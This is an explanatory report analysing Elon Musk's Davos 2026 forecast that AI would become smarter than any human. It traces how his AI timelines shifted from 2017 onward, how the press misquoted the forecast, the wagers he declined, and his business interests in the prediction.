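# Elon Musk's Davos 2026 forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year

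## What did Elon Musk say at Davos in January 2026?

On 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Tesla and SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk said that by the end of the year "we might have AI that is smarter than any human". He added, "I would say no later than next year." According to the Forum's transcript, he then said that "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it five years from now," artificial intelligence (AI) would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively".

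Musk was not equally confident in the three parts of his forecast. He said only that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, so his statement would not be false if no such AI existed on 1 January 2027. He then set a deadline of "no later than next year", or 31 December 2027, softened only by "I would say". For AI smarter than all of humanity together, he said "probably", which usually means more likely than not, and gave the date in two ways that don't quite agree. Five years from the session ends in January 2031, while "2030 or 2031" extends to December 2031.

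Musk hedged less in other forecasts that afternoon. He said Tesla's robotaxis "will be very, very widespread by the end of this year" in the United States, and that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, "three at the latest". Compared with those claims, the "might" in his forecast of AI smarter than any human looks like a real hedge rather than a habit of speech, though some reports, including Euronews (2026), left it out.

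Musk also has a financial stake in AI. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and the software behind it. On 2 February 2026, eleven days after the Davos session, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, as Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). In June SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time; Musk is its chairman and chief executive and holds roughly 85% of the shareholder votes, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (2026). The AI business is now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk gains when people believe that AI is about to become enormously capable, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to want evidence beyond his word.

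### The conversation with Larry Fink

This was Musk's first appearance at Davos, arranged at the last minute. *Musk says US tariffs make solar power a challenge* (2026), from the Australian news agency AAP, notes that he had spent years describing the meeting as elitist, unaccountable and out of touch. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock and the Forum's interim co-chair, interviewed him. Fink began by saying that Tesla's shareholders had earned a compound return of 43% since the company went public, against 21% for BlackRock's, and ended by calling Musk "a great friend". The interview was nothing like a cross-examination, though the Forum's own write-up, Akram's *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, called it "at times somewhat awkward".

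Musk and Fink spent most of the half hour on robots, solar power and rockets, and the forecast came near the end. Fink asked how Musk would describe success with AI or space technology "looking 10 or 20 years out", and whether he felt surer about the next three years than about the next five or ten. Musk first said, "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years." He then gave his dates, all well under 10 years away. Fink replied that only a few minutes remained and that he wanted to "humanize" his guest. When he asked who had inspired Musk, Musk talked about science fiction.

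The forecast is three sentences long, and the only reason Musk gave was "the rate at which AI is progressing". He did not say how he measured that rate or why it pointed to 2026 rather than, say, 2029. He did not define "smarter" or name a test that an AI would have to pass or a field of work in which it would have to outperform people. He also did not say whether he meant one system or all of them together.

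Elsewhere in the session, Musk described what he called the benign scenario, in which robots would outnumber people and produce so much that nobody could think of anything more to ask of them. He expected Tesla to be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027, which was also the latest date he gave for AI smarter than any human. He also said that people need to be "very careful" with AI, and mentioned the *Terminator* films as the future to avoid. He ended by saying that, for quality of life, it is better "to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right. He was talking about how to live, but the advice also has some bearing on how literally to take his dates.

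### The vocabulary of machine intelligence

When people in the field discuss a forecast like this one, they use a handful of terms that Musk mostly did without.

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data. Engineers run a training process that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve, rather than writing rules for answering a question or playing a game. A chatbot such as Grok is a model that people use through a text box. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and may no longer be one a year later as better models arrive.

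Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as a few hundred mathematics problems or a collection of faulty programs to repair. A score means little without a human baseline, which is the score that people of a stated skill level reach on the same tasks. The skill level matters because a model can beat the average adult at algebra and still lose to a professor. Musk said "any human", so the comparison is with the best person alive.

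Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions differ on whether it must perform at the level of an ordinary adult or a trained expert. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. Giella explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the word typically refers to something hypothetical.

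Musk did not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence" at Davos, and his phrases do not exactly match either one. "Smarter than any human" is a higher standard than AGI at the level of an ordinary adult. It may be a lower standard than superintelligence, since an AI only slightly smarter than the smartest person would meet it. "Smarter than all of humanity collectively" goes beyond the usual meaning of superintelligence, which compares AI with individual people rather than with eight billion people who can divide up the work.

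Since autumn 2026, the word "superintelligence" has had a second meaning in the United States, unrelated to ability. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump argued that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". In early December, Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

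Musk took up the new usage within days. Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) that when a user of X asked him on 4 October about renaming his company SpaceXAI, he answered, "Yes, we will make that change". The order changed only a label, so a program that sorts an agency's mail could be called AI in August and SI in October without gaining any new skill. The appearance of "super intelligence" in a government paper, or in the name of Musk's company, is therefore no evidence that his forecast has come true.

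### Electricity as the limit

Musk's other large claim about AI at Davos concerned what holds it back. Fink had asked about the bottlenecks, and whether the gains would spread broadly or stay narrow. Musk took the second half first. AI companies will seek as many customers as they can get, he said, and the cost of AI is already low and "plummeting every year". Open models, which anyone can download and run, were perhaps a year behind the closed ones that companies keep to themselves. Fink went back to the expense of getting there: the compute, the chips, the factories that make them, the power. (Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in operations, when they want the total that went into training a model, or in operations per second, when they want the speed of a chip or a data centre.)

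"The limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power," Musk replied. He said the output of AI chips was rising exponentially, while the electricity supply was growing far more slowly, at a "negligible" few per cent a year. If both trends continued, he expected manufacturers to be making "more chips than we can turn on" very soon, "maybe even later this year". He made an exception for China, where he called the growth in electricity "tremendous".

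Others shared his worry about electricity. On the day of the session, Fortune (2026) cited an energy expert who said that two massive data centres in Santa Clara, California, where the chipmaker Nvidia is based, might stand empty for years before they got power.

Musk's remarks about electricity concerned deployment, which means putting AI to work for its users. He did not say that a power shortage would delay an AI smarter than any human, and he did not mention electricity when he made that forecast some minutes later. The two claims can both be true, because a company might build such an AI and lack the power to run it for everyone who wants it.

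Musk put average American electricity use at 500 gigawatts. A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is used. A terawatt-hour is a unit of energy, equal to 1,000 gigawatts sustained for one hour. Multiplying Musk's figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives annual use of 4,380 terawatt-hours.

A solar panel's rated gigawatts are its maximum output, which it reaches only in strong sun. A power source's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. Musk said that China was installing over 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. He divided by "four or five" to allow for night and weather, a capacity factor of 20 to 25%, and got around 250 gigawatts of steady supply, with batteries to even out the flow. That would be half of average American electricity use, added in a single year. He gave these numbers off the cuff, saying "I believe" and "I don't know" as he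 went, so they need checking before use.

His remedy was more solar power, first on the ground and then in orbit. He said a square of panels 100 miles on each side could power the whole United States, if high tariffs on imported panels did not make it uneconomic. Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards 100 gigawatts a year of solar power in the US, which he thought would take about three years. He also wanted to launch AI data centres as satellites, because a panel in space, with no night, clouds or air in the way, yields about five times as much energy as one on the ground.

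Musk was again describing his own business. Tamsut reported that he meant to use the merger of SpaceX and xAI to build data centres in space, and Michigan Public noted that by June SpaceX was telling investors about "orbital AI compute infrastructure". Customers have more reason to pay for computing in orbit if electricity runs short on Earth.

### How far to trust the transcript

The Forum's transcript is the fullest published record of these words, but it appears to be uncorrected speech-recognition output. At one point it has Fink addressing "Neelan", though he was speaking only with Elon Musk. Tesla's full self-driving software appears as "the force of driving". Where Akram has Musk speaking of "amazing abundance for all", the transcript at one point has "a bund as a whole".

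Other reports confirm the wording of the forecast. PPC Land, a trade news site for marketers, has the same wording for 2030 or 2031, and Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively* includes both "might" and "no later than". The sentence about chips is also reliable, since Fortune quotes it with "maybe even later this year". Akram's version omits that phrase, which is the only date in the claim. The same page has the video of the session, which is the better source where a word is in doubt.

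One of the doubtful words is a number in Musk's argument, the yearly growth of electricity. The transcript has "10 percent, 4 percent a year, max", which makes no sense. Reports of the session give different figures: four per cent in pv magazine USA (2026), three to four in PPC Land, and four to five in Business Today (2026). Three to four seems most likely, because "three, four percent a year, max" is a natural thing to say and transcription software could easily mishear "three".

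## How have Musk's dates for AI moved, and how reliable are his forecasts?

Long before Davos, Musk was predicting when AI would overtake people. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in 2017 he responded to a study forecasting that AI would outperform people at everything by 2060. Musk thought it would happen sooner, around 2030 to 2040.

In July 2020 Musk gave a much nearer date, telling the New York Times that AI would be far smarter than people in less than five years. The Independent quoted him as saying that very clever people overlooked this out of "hubris", because they did not think a computer could ever match them. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020) restated his forecast as a deadline of 2025. Musk expected things to get "unstable or weird" by then, but not catastrophic.

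Two years later, around the start of June 2022, Musk gave a later date, telling Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The entrepreneurs Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) thought even that was far too soon and offered him a wager in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk again gave an earlier date, the end of 2025. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that this replaced his 2029 date for full AGI. Musk had posted much the same forecast in March, with 2029 as the year AI would be smarter than all humans combined. In May, when Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick asked him how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026*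 (2025). In late December, evidently of 2024, he was still giving the end of 2025, according to Sina's *马斯克预测:2027年左右AI智力或将反超人类* (2026).

In December 2025, the month before his Davos forecast, Musk told xAI staff that the company could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026.

Musk gave three more dates in the summer and autumn of 2026. His July forecast, made in an interview with The Economist, was again about all of humanity; the transcript appears in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). On 31 August he made a forecast about digital work in a reply on X to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post. In September he replied to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued in 2021 that almost every science would become a branch of computer science over 10 to 20 years. Musk called that timetable "conservative"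 and gave his own.

| Made | Target | Date given | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms people at everything | around 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years | Mehta |
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | within five years, so by July 2025 | under 60 months | The Independent |
| About 1 June 2022 | AGI | by 2029 | about 7 years | Wadhwa and Marcus |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | "probably around the end of next year" (2025) | 21 months | Marcus |
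| April 2024 | AI's "sentient compute" exceeds all humans | "in 5 years" (April 2029) | 60 months | Marcus |
| May 2024 | AGI | "Next year" (2025) | about 19 months | Gizmodo |
| December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | 12 months | Sina |
| December 2025 | AGI, at xAI | within a couple of years, perhaps 2026 | about 13 months at the earliest | Gizmodo |
| January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human" | perhaps end of 2026; end of 2027 at the latest | 11 or 23 months | World Economic Forum |
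| January 2026 | AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively" | probably 2030 or 2031 | about 60 months | World Economic Forum |
| July 2026 | AI exceeds "the sum of human intelligence" | "Roughly five years" (July 2031) | 60 months | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| August 2026 | AI does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | end of 2027 | 16 months | Marcus |
| September 2026 | AI will "beat all fields" | end of 2027, "or maybe 2028, at the latest" | 15 or 27 months | Mehta |

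Since September Musk has given one new time frame. On Tim Pool's podcast, as reported in early December by Куницына (2026), in *Маск*, he said that in 10 to 15 years AI would most likely be several orders of magnitude smarter than all people together. This target is higher than any in the table, so it doesn't replace his five-year date for AI overtaking them. He gave no date in his other remarks about superintelligence in these months. On 19 October, Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026) reported a post in which he expected a "super-persuasive" superintelligence to overwhelm a great many people at once, possibly himself included. In a podcast covered on 3 December by ifeng's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026), he said that digital intelligence would eventually far exceed humanity's. He also said that nobody had yet shown digital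 superintelligence to be reliable, whereas people had shown that they could survive on Earth.

On 22 November, Musk replied to the science presenter Liv Boeree on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The quotation comes from two second-hand sources, a forum post by srmanuel (2026), *Welcome to the Singularity*, and a blog entry by Mark (2026), *Elon Musk*. Taken literally, the post means that the first part of the Davos forecast came true more than five weeks before the end of the year.

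There are reasons not to take it literally. Musk named no system or test. Since October he had also been using "super intelligence" as the new name for AI of any kind, in line with Trump's order. He also applies the word "singularity" freely, though it usually means the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development. Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026) reports that he said in a podcast recorded in December 2025 that the world was already in the singularity. On the day he replied to Boeree, he also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software.

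### How far the dates slipped

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the two people who offered the 2022 wager, compared Musk's forecasts from April 2024 and August 2026 and concluded that Musk had pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. The target moved 24 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, in the roughly 29 months between the two statements.

Musk's target date moved 24 months later in 29 months, so he came much closer to keeping a constant lead time between forecast and target than to keeping a fixed date. The lead time shrank by only five months, from 21 to 16. At that pace it would not reach zero until 2034, though two forecasts are far too few for a real projection.

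Mehta draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, writing that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking". That is a fair comparison of his 2017 and 2024 forecasts, between which his date moved earlier, from the 2030s to 2025. Mehta also counts the Davos forecast as a shortening, but its date, the end of 2026, is a year later than the end of 2025.

Marcus's comparison is also incomplete, because it omits Musk's January forecast at Davos. Musk had already given the end of 2027 as his outer limit there, and his August date was no later than that. By August, though, he had dropped the earlier possibility, the end of 2026. In September he kept the end of 2027 but added "maybe 2028", which extended the outer limit by a year.

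The targets also differ. An AI "smarter than any one human" could reason better than the cleverest person alive and still do worse than some specialists in their own fields. To do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, an AI would have to beat every one of those specialists, from the best tax lawyer to the best film editor, which no person has ever been able to do. The August target is harder in this respect, so a later date for it doesn't necessarily mean that Musk had given up the earlier date for the easier one.

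In another respect the August target is easier, since Musk left out any work that requires "shaping atoms". By his own account, that is a huge exclusion. In a podcast broadcast on 20 October, summarized in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he estimated that digital superintelligence alone would raise the world's output of goods and services by 20 to 30%, and he expected the explosive growth to come from robots. It isn't obvious, though, that the April 2024 forecast covered physical work, since people don't usually judge how smart someone is by their skill at manual work.

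He also sounded surer in August. He hedged the 2024 forecast with "my guess" and "probably", but wrote in the 2026 post that AI "will be able to" do these things. The post names no profession, though some coverage made it more specific. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) listed coding, legal work, accounting and customer support among the fields Musk had named, but took the list from a summary circulating on X.

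So 24 months is a rough figure for the slippage, and probably too high if the August target is the harder of the two. It is much more certain that the 2025 prediction failed. The best evidence comes from Musk himself, who told Fink three weeks after the date had passed that the world "might" have AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026.

Musk's date for AI surpassing all of humanity has stayed about five years away. In April 2024 he put it five years off, at Davos he said "call it five years", and in July 2026 he said "Roughly five years is my guess". The implied date moved from April 2029 to July 2031, slipping 27 months in 27 months.

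That match is partly due to round numbers. People who say "five years" rarely mean exactly 60 months, and if each of the two statements could be off by a year either way, the real movement was anywhere from three to 51 months. The wording also changed. In 2024 Musk spoke of the total "sentient compute" of AI exceeding that of all humans, which measures hardware more than ability. Morris paraphrased this as AI smarter than every human on Earth, which can also mean smarter than each person individually.

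The date also did not slip steadily. According to Sina's headline, Musk forecast in December 2024 that AI would overtake humans in about 2027. If "humans" means humanity as a whole, Musk brought the date forward by about two years during 2024 and then pushed it back by three or four years at Davos.

His July interview is hard to reconcile with his later posts. He told The Economist that in about five years AI would be able to do everything better than people, "apart from being human perhaps". Less than six weeks later he gave the end of 2027 as the date for everything digital. Both forecasts can be right if physical work takes until 2031. But by September he was saying that AI would "beat all fields" by 2028 at the latest. Either he was excluding some fields, or he had brought the date for everything forward by about three years over the summer without saying why.

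### The other forecasts in the Davos talk

Musk made several forecasts at Davos about his own products, with deadlines in 2026. These ought to be his most reliable, because he runs the companies, sees the test results, and can move engineers between projects when a deadline is at risk.

Musk said that some of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots were doing simple tasks in the factory and that by the end of the year "they'll be doing more complex tasks", still in an industrial setting. That forecast is easy to meet, because almost any task is more complex than a simple one. Gizmodo had pointed out a month earlier that Musk still had to get Optimus working without a person steering it remotely. In September 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use anywhere came close to 1% of a person's productivity, and that the figure was hardly growing. His remark does not refute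 the forecast, since a robot can do a complex task very slowly, but it suggests that fulfilling the forecast would mean little in practice.

Musk hedged least on robotaxis, which he said "will be" widespread in the United States by the end of the year. He called self-driving cars "essentially a solved problem", though Tesla's service then ran in only a few cities. He gave no number of cities, cars or rides, so Tesla might count a service in ten cities as widespread when others would not. His November claim about safer driving software doesn't show whether robotaxis became widespread, since the software can improve without the service expanding to new cities.

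Musk expected Europe to approve supervised self-driving, in which a human driver stays responsible, "hopefully next month" (February 2026), with "maybe a similar timing" for China. He also hoped SpaceX would prove in 2026 that its Starship rocket was fully reusable. SpaceX had by then landed the lower stage of its smaller Falcon 9 rocket over 500 times, but the upper stage burned up on every flight, at a cost Musk compared to that of a small or medium-sized jet. He said full reuse would cut the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100.

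The tally below leaves out all of these forecasts because this report has no confirmed outcome for European or Chinese approval, Starship or the spread of the robotaxis, and the Optimus forecast is too vague to be proved wrong. If they were scored, a missed forecast with "hopefully" would count as a smaller error than one with "will be", which Musk used only for the robotaxis.

### The track record

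Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 missed forecasts about AI and automation by 30 people, with deadlines that had passed by 28 August 2026. Six are Musk's, more than anyone else's. Four of those are about self-driving. He promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive for 2017, a million robotaxis and hands-free self-driving for 2020, and an unsupervised robotaxi launch in Austin, which had safety drivers. The other two are his AI forecasts of 2020 and 2024.

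A list of misses cannot show how often someone is wrong, because it leaves out every forecast that came true. Musk also makes far more public predictions than most people, and Keenable counts each one separately even when it revises an earlier one. The list is better evidence of the direction of the errors. Of the 44 misses, 42 were too optimistic about the date, so Musk shares this bias with most of the people on the list.

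Musk's dates outside AI have slipped too. Morris notes that Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years after the date Musk first gave, and that Musk once expected SpaceX to be flying to Mars by 2024 but by April of that year had moved the date to 2029. No one has gone to Mars, but customers can buy a Cybertruck, and by Musk's account at Davos, passengers in a few American cities could take a Tesla robotaxi, six years after he had expected there to be a million of them.

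The lead time has been the steadiest feature of Musk's AI forecasts since 2024. The earliest date he gave for AI matching or passing a human was always 11 to 21 months away, and in five of the seven statements he said "next year". Anyone who knew only that Musk was about to make a forecast could have guessed the date, so the date conveyed very little.

Musk's forecasts before 2024 did not follow this pattern. His lead time was under five years in 2020 and about seven in 2022, which made his date around four years later. In 2024 he moved it earlier by about as much. A habit of being late does not explain changes in both directions. He seems to have changed his mind, perhaps in response to what AI could do at the time, although he seldom explained why.

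Marcus's less charitable explanation is that Musk's errors nearly always lean in the direction that helps his share prices. The timing gives this some support. Musk's run of "next year" forecasts began after he had founded xAI, and Morris reported that in April 2024 he was seeking billions of dollars from investors at a valuation of up to $18 billion. But his 2020 forecast was just as bold, and he made it three years before xAI existed, when he was mostly warning people about AI, so a wish to promote a chatbot cannot explain it. He did have something else to sell at the time, since he presented his brain-implant company Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI.

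Musk thinks he predicts better than most people and that they don't believe him. "People don’t realise that what I’m saying will come to pass," he says in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. The magazine credits him with mass-producing electric cars and building reusable rockets "against all odds", and considers his predictions worth taking seriously because he is doing so much to shape the future himself.

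The forecasts that haven't expired make a better case for Musk. In 2022 he gave a date of 2029, which Wadhwa and Marcus thought so rash that they and others put up $500,000 against it. That date is still three years away, and his even older range of 2030 to 2040 is also still open. So far, Musk has been wrong only when he forecast five years or less ahead, not when he forecast seven or more.

In 2026 Musk's rivals also came round to something like his timetable for AI, which few people could have said of his robotaxi forecasts in 2020. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading AI developers believed their technology had reached the threshold of the singularity, as Musk had said eight months earlier. At the start of September Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI and is on bad terms with Musk, said that superintelligence might be coming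 soon, which he had not thought a year before. Like Musk, these people have companies to promote, and Marcus disputed their claims in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, that AI has advanced a long way on some and not on others, and that no single moment will mark the change. He preferred "foothills", the more modest word used by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

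How late Musk's forecasts were depends on when, or whether, what he predicted arrived. If his November post was right and superintelligence was here by 22 November 2026, his 2020 forecast of under five years would have come true after about six years and four months. That is about a quarter longer than he predicted, which would be a very good result for a forecast of that length. His April 2024 forecast of 21 months would have come true after 31 and a half, or 50% longer. His 2022 forecast would have been too cautious by two or three years, and his Davos forecast would be the first of his short-range AI forecasts to come true on time. If no AI yet meets the standard, the 2020 forecast is more than 16 months late and the 2024 forecast more than 11.

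## How was the prediction reported and received?

The Reuters report on Musk's Davos appearance, *In Davos debut, Musk says US tariffs make solar power a challenge* (M, Sophia and Sriram, 2026), led with the tariffs and Tesla's targets and left out his forecast about AI overtaking people. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ opened with nearly the same sentence as Reuters.

Other outlets led with robots. An AFP story ran in Free Malaysia Today as *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all* (2026) and under the same headline on the South African broadcaster eNCA. Axios put Tesla's plan to sell humanoid robots in its headline. Euronews's *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance* (Brezar, 2026) opened with robots outnumbering people. Fortune's *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026) opened with aliens and gave no date for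 AI surpassing humans, while another Fortune article led with electricity.

The forecast led coverage mostly in India, in Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026), NDTV's *Davos 2026* (2026), Lokmat Times and Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026). It also led Umeh's (2026) report in Nigeria's Vanguard, *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*. Editors elsewhere had some reason to pass over it, since Musk had been giving dates like this for years, whereas his complaint about tariffs put him at odds with President Trump, and European approval of Tesla's driving software was supposedly weeks away.

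Ten outlets that covered the session at length, including Reuters and Cryptopolitan, in *Elon Musk steals the show at Davos*, quoted nobody responding to the forecast. PPC Land came closest by comparing it with predictions that Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, had published in November 2025, before Musk spoke. Vogels expected AI to augment people and did not forecast superintelligence within five years. Rogelberg quoted a critic, the historian Rebecca Charbonneau, from an article almost a year old. Charbonneau had argued that technology leaders see only two futures, limitless prosperity or collapse, and use the danger of collapse to justify extreme measures. Her criticism fits Musk's talk of "amazing abundance" or the *Terminator*, but it does not address when AI might surpass humans.

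### How the wording changed

Many published versions of the forecast were bolder than what Musk had said. The table compares some of them with the World Economic Forum transcript. It includes *Musk Tells Davos AI Will Be Smarter than Humanity by Early 2027*, from the telecoms trade site Inside Telecom, coverage by the business site Quartz (2026), and Mint's "Quote of the Day" item, *Elon Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence by end of 2026*.

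| Source | Published version | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Free Malaysia Today | The AI boom "will create" models smarter than any human by the end of 2026 | "might have" |
| Business Today | "Definitely by next year" | "I would say no later than next year" |
| NDTV | AI was already "smarter than any individual human" in 2026 | "might", by the end of the year |
| Cryptopolitan | AI will out-think all humans combined by 2027 | "probably by 2030 or 2031" |
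| Inside Telecom | AI will exceed any individual human by the end of 2025, and humanity by early 2027 | end of 2026 or 2027, and 2030 or 2031 |
| Mint | "By the end of 2026, AI will surpass human intelligence" | no such sentence |
| Firstpost | "AI could be smarter than any individual human this year" | "might have AI that is smarter than any human" |
| Quartz | "no later than the end of next year" | "no later than next year" |

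The last two changes are harmless, although words in quotation marks ought to be the speaker's own. The others change the claim. Business Today used "definitely", which presented an opinion as a certainty. Cryptopolitan credited Musk with "rare certitude" and moved his date for AI surpassing all of humanity three or four years earlier. Inside Telecom gave a date for AI surpassing a single human that had already passed when Musk spoke. That date may be a mistake, or it may come from his older forecast.

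Reports dropped "might" from Musk's forecast more often than any other word. eNCA's copy of the AFP story starts the quotation just after that word, so Musk seems to make the prediction without qualification. A second NDTV article, *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026), called the forecast a "bombshell" in its headline but quoted him correctly, including "might". Umeh's headline kept a hedge with the single word "may".

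Readers who remember "will" may call the forecast wrong on 1 January 2027, a year before Musk's own deadline.

### What the critics said

Quartz published the sharpest of the early reports, comparing the appearance to a "rerun" and writing that Musk had turned prediction into "a business line". It argued that a date like the end of next year is near enough for investors to include in their models but far enough away that they will forgive a missed deadline. As evidence, it cited Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, including his 2019 promise of more than a million robotaxis "next year for sure". Quartz offered no evidence about AI models themselves, so it gave reasons to distrust Musk but left open whether he was right this time.

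Marcus made a broader complaint in September, in reply to Musk's August post about digital work rather than to the Davos talk. He wrote that journalists report what a chief executive says without examining it. He added that Musk gives a new date whenever the old one passes, and that his errors always run in the direction that lifts his share prices. His example was The Information, a technology news site, which had reported Musk's latest forecasts about robots and the economy without trying to evaluate them. Marcus argued that technology reporters should question motives and track records, as political reporters routinely do. He had the same complaint about coverage of Sam Altman.

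The January coverage supports his claim about journalists, and the move from 2025 to 2027 supports his claim about dates. His point about share prices is weaker, since most of the people on Keenable's list of missed forecasts erred in the same direction as Musk.

Musk answered this kind of criticism in July, without naming Marcus. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that his "batting average" was very high for a human and that his predictions will come true, "maybe not exactly in the timing that I thought". The website Clearer Thinking found that of 43 dated predictions by Musk on all subjects, about 16%, or roughly seven, came true on time.

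Musk claims to be right about what happens more than about when, so he could accept that figure and still defend himself. That defence doesn't help the Davos forecast much, because without its dates the forecast is only that AI will some day be smarter than people, which many of his critics would grant.

### The wagers Musk did not take up

Marcus has tried three times to get Musk to bet on his predicted dates. In 2022, when Musk gave 2029 for AGI, Marcus offered a $100,000 bet in an open letter. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* also called Musk's record on timelines "spotty". The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell suggested registering the bet on longbets.org, a public site for such wagers. Wadhwa matched the stake, as he recounts in Dialogue Review's *My $100,000 bet for Elon Musk*, and other technology experts brought the total to $500,000 at even odds. Musk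 would win if AI passed three of five tests by 2029, but he did not accept the bet.

Astral Codex Ten (2022), a blog that follows forecasting, commented that people in these arguments can never agree on what AGI is, so they have to invent a definition each time. Marcus's tests were an attempt at such a definition.

The second offer followed Musk's April 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus put up $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised it to $10 million, as Marcus announced in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. In a follow-up, Marcus reported that The Wall Street Journal had asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply. On a prediction market one of his readers set up, 93% thought Musk would not take the bet. Marcus offered another $1 million after the August 2026 post, and again heard nothing.

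Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doesn't believe his own dates. Brezar gives Musk's fortune in January as $779 billion, so $1 million to him was like $1.28 to someone with a million dollars. He would have gained almost nothing by winning, and losing would have given his critics something to hold against him. The 2024 terms were also hard to meet. Marcus took Musk to mean an AI able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so Marcus could have won the bet by finding one task the AI couldn't do. He admitted that in Musk's place he would have declined too.

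The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did accept a bet with more carefully defined terms. It covers ten tasks and runs to the end of 2027, which is also Musk's outer limit from Davos. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage allow for AI that could do a task but that nobody has applied to it. They suggest a budget of about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. Musk has never specified a test in this much detail.

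### What Musk stood to gain

According to Rogelberg, Tesla was worth $1.4 trillion and SpaceX $800 billion in January 2026. Much of that value depended on things that did not exist yet. By July, SpaceX had absorbed xAI and gone public, and The Economist put its value at $1.6 trillion, down from a peak of $2.6 trillion just after trading began. The magazine's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told Musk that, based on the share prospectus, the vast majority of SpaceX's revenue looked likely to come from AI.

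Musk's claims at Davos together served his commercial interests, since the forecast made his AI company look more valuable and a power shortage would help sell his solar panels and rockets. His interest in chips is mainly as a customer, because he needs them to run Grok. He told The Economist that chips would become the constraint again once data centres in space had eased the power shortage.

Musk would have had a reason to make these claims whether or not they were true, so his word is weaker evidence for them than the word of someone with nothing to sell, though it isn't evidence against them. Belief in AI can also come before a financial interest in it, since people who expect AI to transform the world tend to invest in it. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, well before he had Grok to promote.

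Musk doesn't always promote his own business interests. PPC Land understood his solar plan to mean making panels in the United States, where high tariffs on Chinese panels would protect him from his cheapest competitors, yet he complained about those tariffs at Davos. Marcus also has something at stake, though far less money, because he has been predicting the limits of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, since 2001.

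### Supporters and missing replies

Fink, a friend of Musk's, was the first person to respond. At the end of the session he endorsed Musk's general outlook without commenting on the dates, calling himself "totally inspired" by Musk's vision of the future and adding, "I agree with his optimism."

Later supporters were also selective. In July 2026, *Elon Musk's version*, in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, urged readers to separate Musk the entrepreneur, whom it considered worth studying, from Musk the politician, whose views it called "often reprehensible". The Economist considered Musk's predictions worth taking seriously, but noted that his choice to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests".

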